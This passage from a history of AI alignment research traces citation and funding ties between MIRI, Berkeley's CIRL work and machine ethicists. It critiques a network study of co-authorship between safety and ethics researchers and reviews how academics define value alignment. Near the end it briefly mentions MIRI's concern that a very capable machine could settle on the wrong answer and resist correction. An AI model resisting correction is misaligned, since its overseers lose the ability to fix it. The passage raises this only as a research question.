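Acknowledgements record a weaker kind of contact, such as reading a draft or talking through an idea. The acknowledgements in the second agenda list about ten people, including Christiano, Amodei, Olah, Armstrong and Evans, but nobody from the Berkeley group and no machine ethicists. Sotala thanks Eren Sezener, who commented on the criteria that Sotala uses in the same paper to evaluate Sezener's rival proposal for defining human values.

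The CIRL paper acknowledges funding from the Future of Life Institute and from DARPA, which had also supported Riedl's work, so the US military and donors worried about extinction paid for the same research. Sotala, who also had a Future of Life grant, cites Russell twice, but the CIRL paper does not cite Sotala. Researchers with a common funder often know nothing of one another's work, so shared funding is not a reason to expect more citation than this.

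### Safety and ethics since 2020

Five papers can show how people cited each other, but not how typical those papers were. In the largest study of the question, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller examined co-authorship instead of citations. They collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics or security. They then searched these for 114 keywords typical of AI safety and 102 typical of AI ethics, and used a language model to discard papers that matched a keyword but did not belong to either field. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

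A paper's score is the number of its safety keywords divided by the number of all its matching keywords. A paper that scores 1 is pure safety, and one that scores 0 is pure ethics. About 45% of the papers fell into each group, and 9.5% were mixed.

Roytburg and Miller's main result is that homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group, was 83.1% for authors. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their links with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% with other ethics researchers. The overall share is higher than either group's because each link between the groups lowers both groups' shares but counts only once in the total. For every such link, there are about 2.77 links within safety (0.735 ÷ 0.265) and 2.14 within ethics (0.682 ÷ 0.318), so about 4.92 of every 5.92 links, or 83.1%, are within a group.

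The arithmetic works only if every author in the calculation is on one side or the other. But 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, whom the network was supposed to cover, had mixed records. Roytburg and Miller must either have left these people out or assigned each of them to a side. If they left them out, 83.1% describes only the half of the field that had never mixed the two subjects, and it is not very surprising that those on opposite sides seldom worked together.

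The two groups have roughly equal numbers of links, so about 51% of links would fall within a group if authors ignored the division when choosing collaborators. The true figure is well above that, and Roytburg and Miller confirmed with two kinds of randomised network that chance does not explain it. How deep the division goes depends on how one treats the mixed half.

Their second claim, that a few people connect the two fields, is weaker. The abstract says that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics, but the results give that figure for authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When the labels "safety" and "ethics" were shuffled at random among the same authors, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people link everyone else in almost any network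 of scientists, so these authors would have been nearly as central without a division between safety and ethics.

The same goes for the finding that the links are fragile. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of chains that ran through the top 5% fell from 88.1% to 50.8%. With shuffled labels, it fell slightly more, from 86.4% to 47.5%.

Their most convincing figure is less dramatic. A chain of at most five co-author links connects a safety researcher to an ethics researcher in 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled, so the two groups are somewhat harder to connect than they would be by chance.

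Roytburg and Miller suggest two reasons for the division. Ethics researchers complain that concern about existential risk diverts money and attention from people AI already harms. Engineers on the safety side complain that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. The dispute between Tufts and Berkeley, over whether a reward function can represent a norm, was not much like either complaint.

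That difference limits what the study can show about the earlier period. Its "ethics" category is mostly research on fairness, accountability and transparency in systems that people already use, with only a small part devoted to machine ethics in the Andersons' sense. The study begins two years after the AAAI workshops became a conference. It also leaves out preprints, journals and technical reports, so neither of MIRI's agendas would have qualified even if it had gone back that far. Because its scores depend on vocabulary, a paper that criticizes alignment research scores higher on safety for using the field's terms, and the paper by Arnold and colleagues would probably have been rated as mixed.

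### Where academics get their definitions

In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) asked what researchers mean by "value alignment", a question that bears more directly on the years after 2014. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for computer science papers up to November 2023 and found 734. They kept 128, added 44 from those papers' bibliographies, and sorted passages from the resulting 172 into themes, using the full text for 85.

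In McKinlay and colleagues' timeline, publication began in earnest around 2015, shortly after Russell's comment on Edge and MIRI's agenda, and generally increased from then on. Those two events, or the Future of Life Institute's letter and grants, may have started the academic field, but the general growth of machine learning in the same years would explain the timing equally well. McKinlay and colleagues do not try to separate these causes.

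McKinlay and colleagues found that definitions of value alignment were diverse and often shallow, and that some papers gave none. They think one family of definitions, about coordinating the objective functions of people and machines, probably stems from the CIRL paper, which they call influential. This is a judgement based on wide reading, as they do not count how many definitions derive from that paper. They also report that the papers they reviewed frequently cited Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines*, with its division into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid methods.

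The academic literature on value alignment grew out of at least two lines of work, one from Berkeley and one from machine ethics, which had not cited each other. In 2016, for example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not mention Wallach and Allen. Within a few years, other authors were drawing on both lines of work.

Another family of definitions came from research on multi-agent systems, which studies how independent programs or people can act together under common rules. McKinlay and colleagues cite work by Marc Serramia and by Carles Sierra, each with several co-authors, that defines value alignment as a relation between norms and values. These researchers ask which rules a group should adopt if it holds certain values. In the letter carrier's courtyard, for example, a norm that keeps every robot on the paving would be well aligned with care for the garden if obeying it leads to states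 of the world that rank higher by that value. The same norm might be badly aligned with prompt delivery, and the designer would have to weigh the two values against each other.

In this approach, somebody states the values at the outset and the task is to choose norms for everyone, whereas Berkeley's CIRL robot has to find out what one person values. The Tufts researchers had also focused on norms, but as limits on a single learning agent. A machine that only had to follow well-chosen norms would not need to infer anyone's reward function, though somebody would still have to decide whose values the norms should serve.

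McKinlay and colleagues arrive at their own definition of value alignment as a continuing process. In this process, people and machines work out what abstract values require in different settings, within the limits of what either can understand, and balance the demands of groups that disagree. The CIRL game, by contrast, has one human with a fixed reward function. Neither includes MIRI's question of what happens if a very capable machine settles on the wrong answer and resists correction.

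The review was unlikely to find that question in MIRI's own words, because it took its initial papers from a database of finished academic publications and MIRI published much of its work as technical reports and forum posts. One person sorted the papers, and a paper had to define value alignment to be included, although some vague definitions evidently got through. The review is therefore good evidence of what academics wrote, but not of what they had read elsewhere. For example, the only rationalist source among the CIRL paper's 26 references is Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so some of those who took their definition from Berkeley were indirectly picking up a little of Bostrom's thinking.
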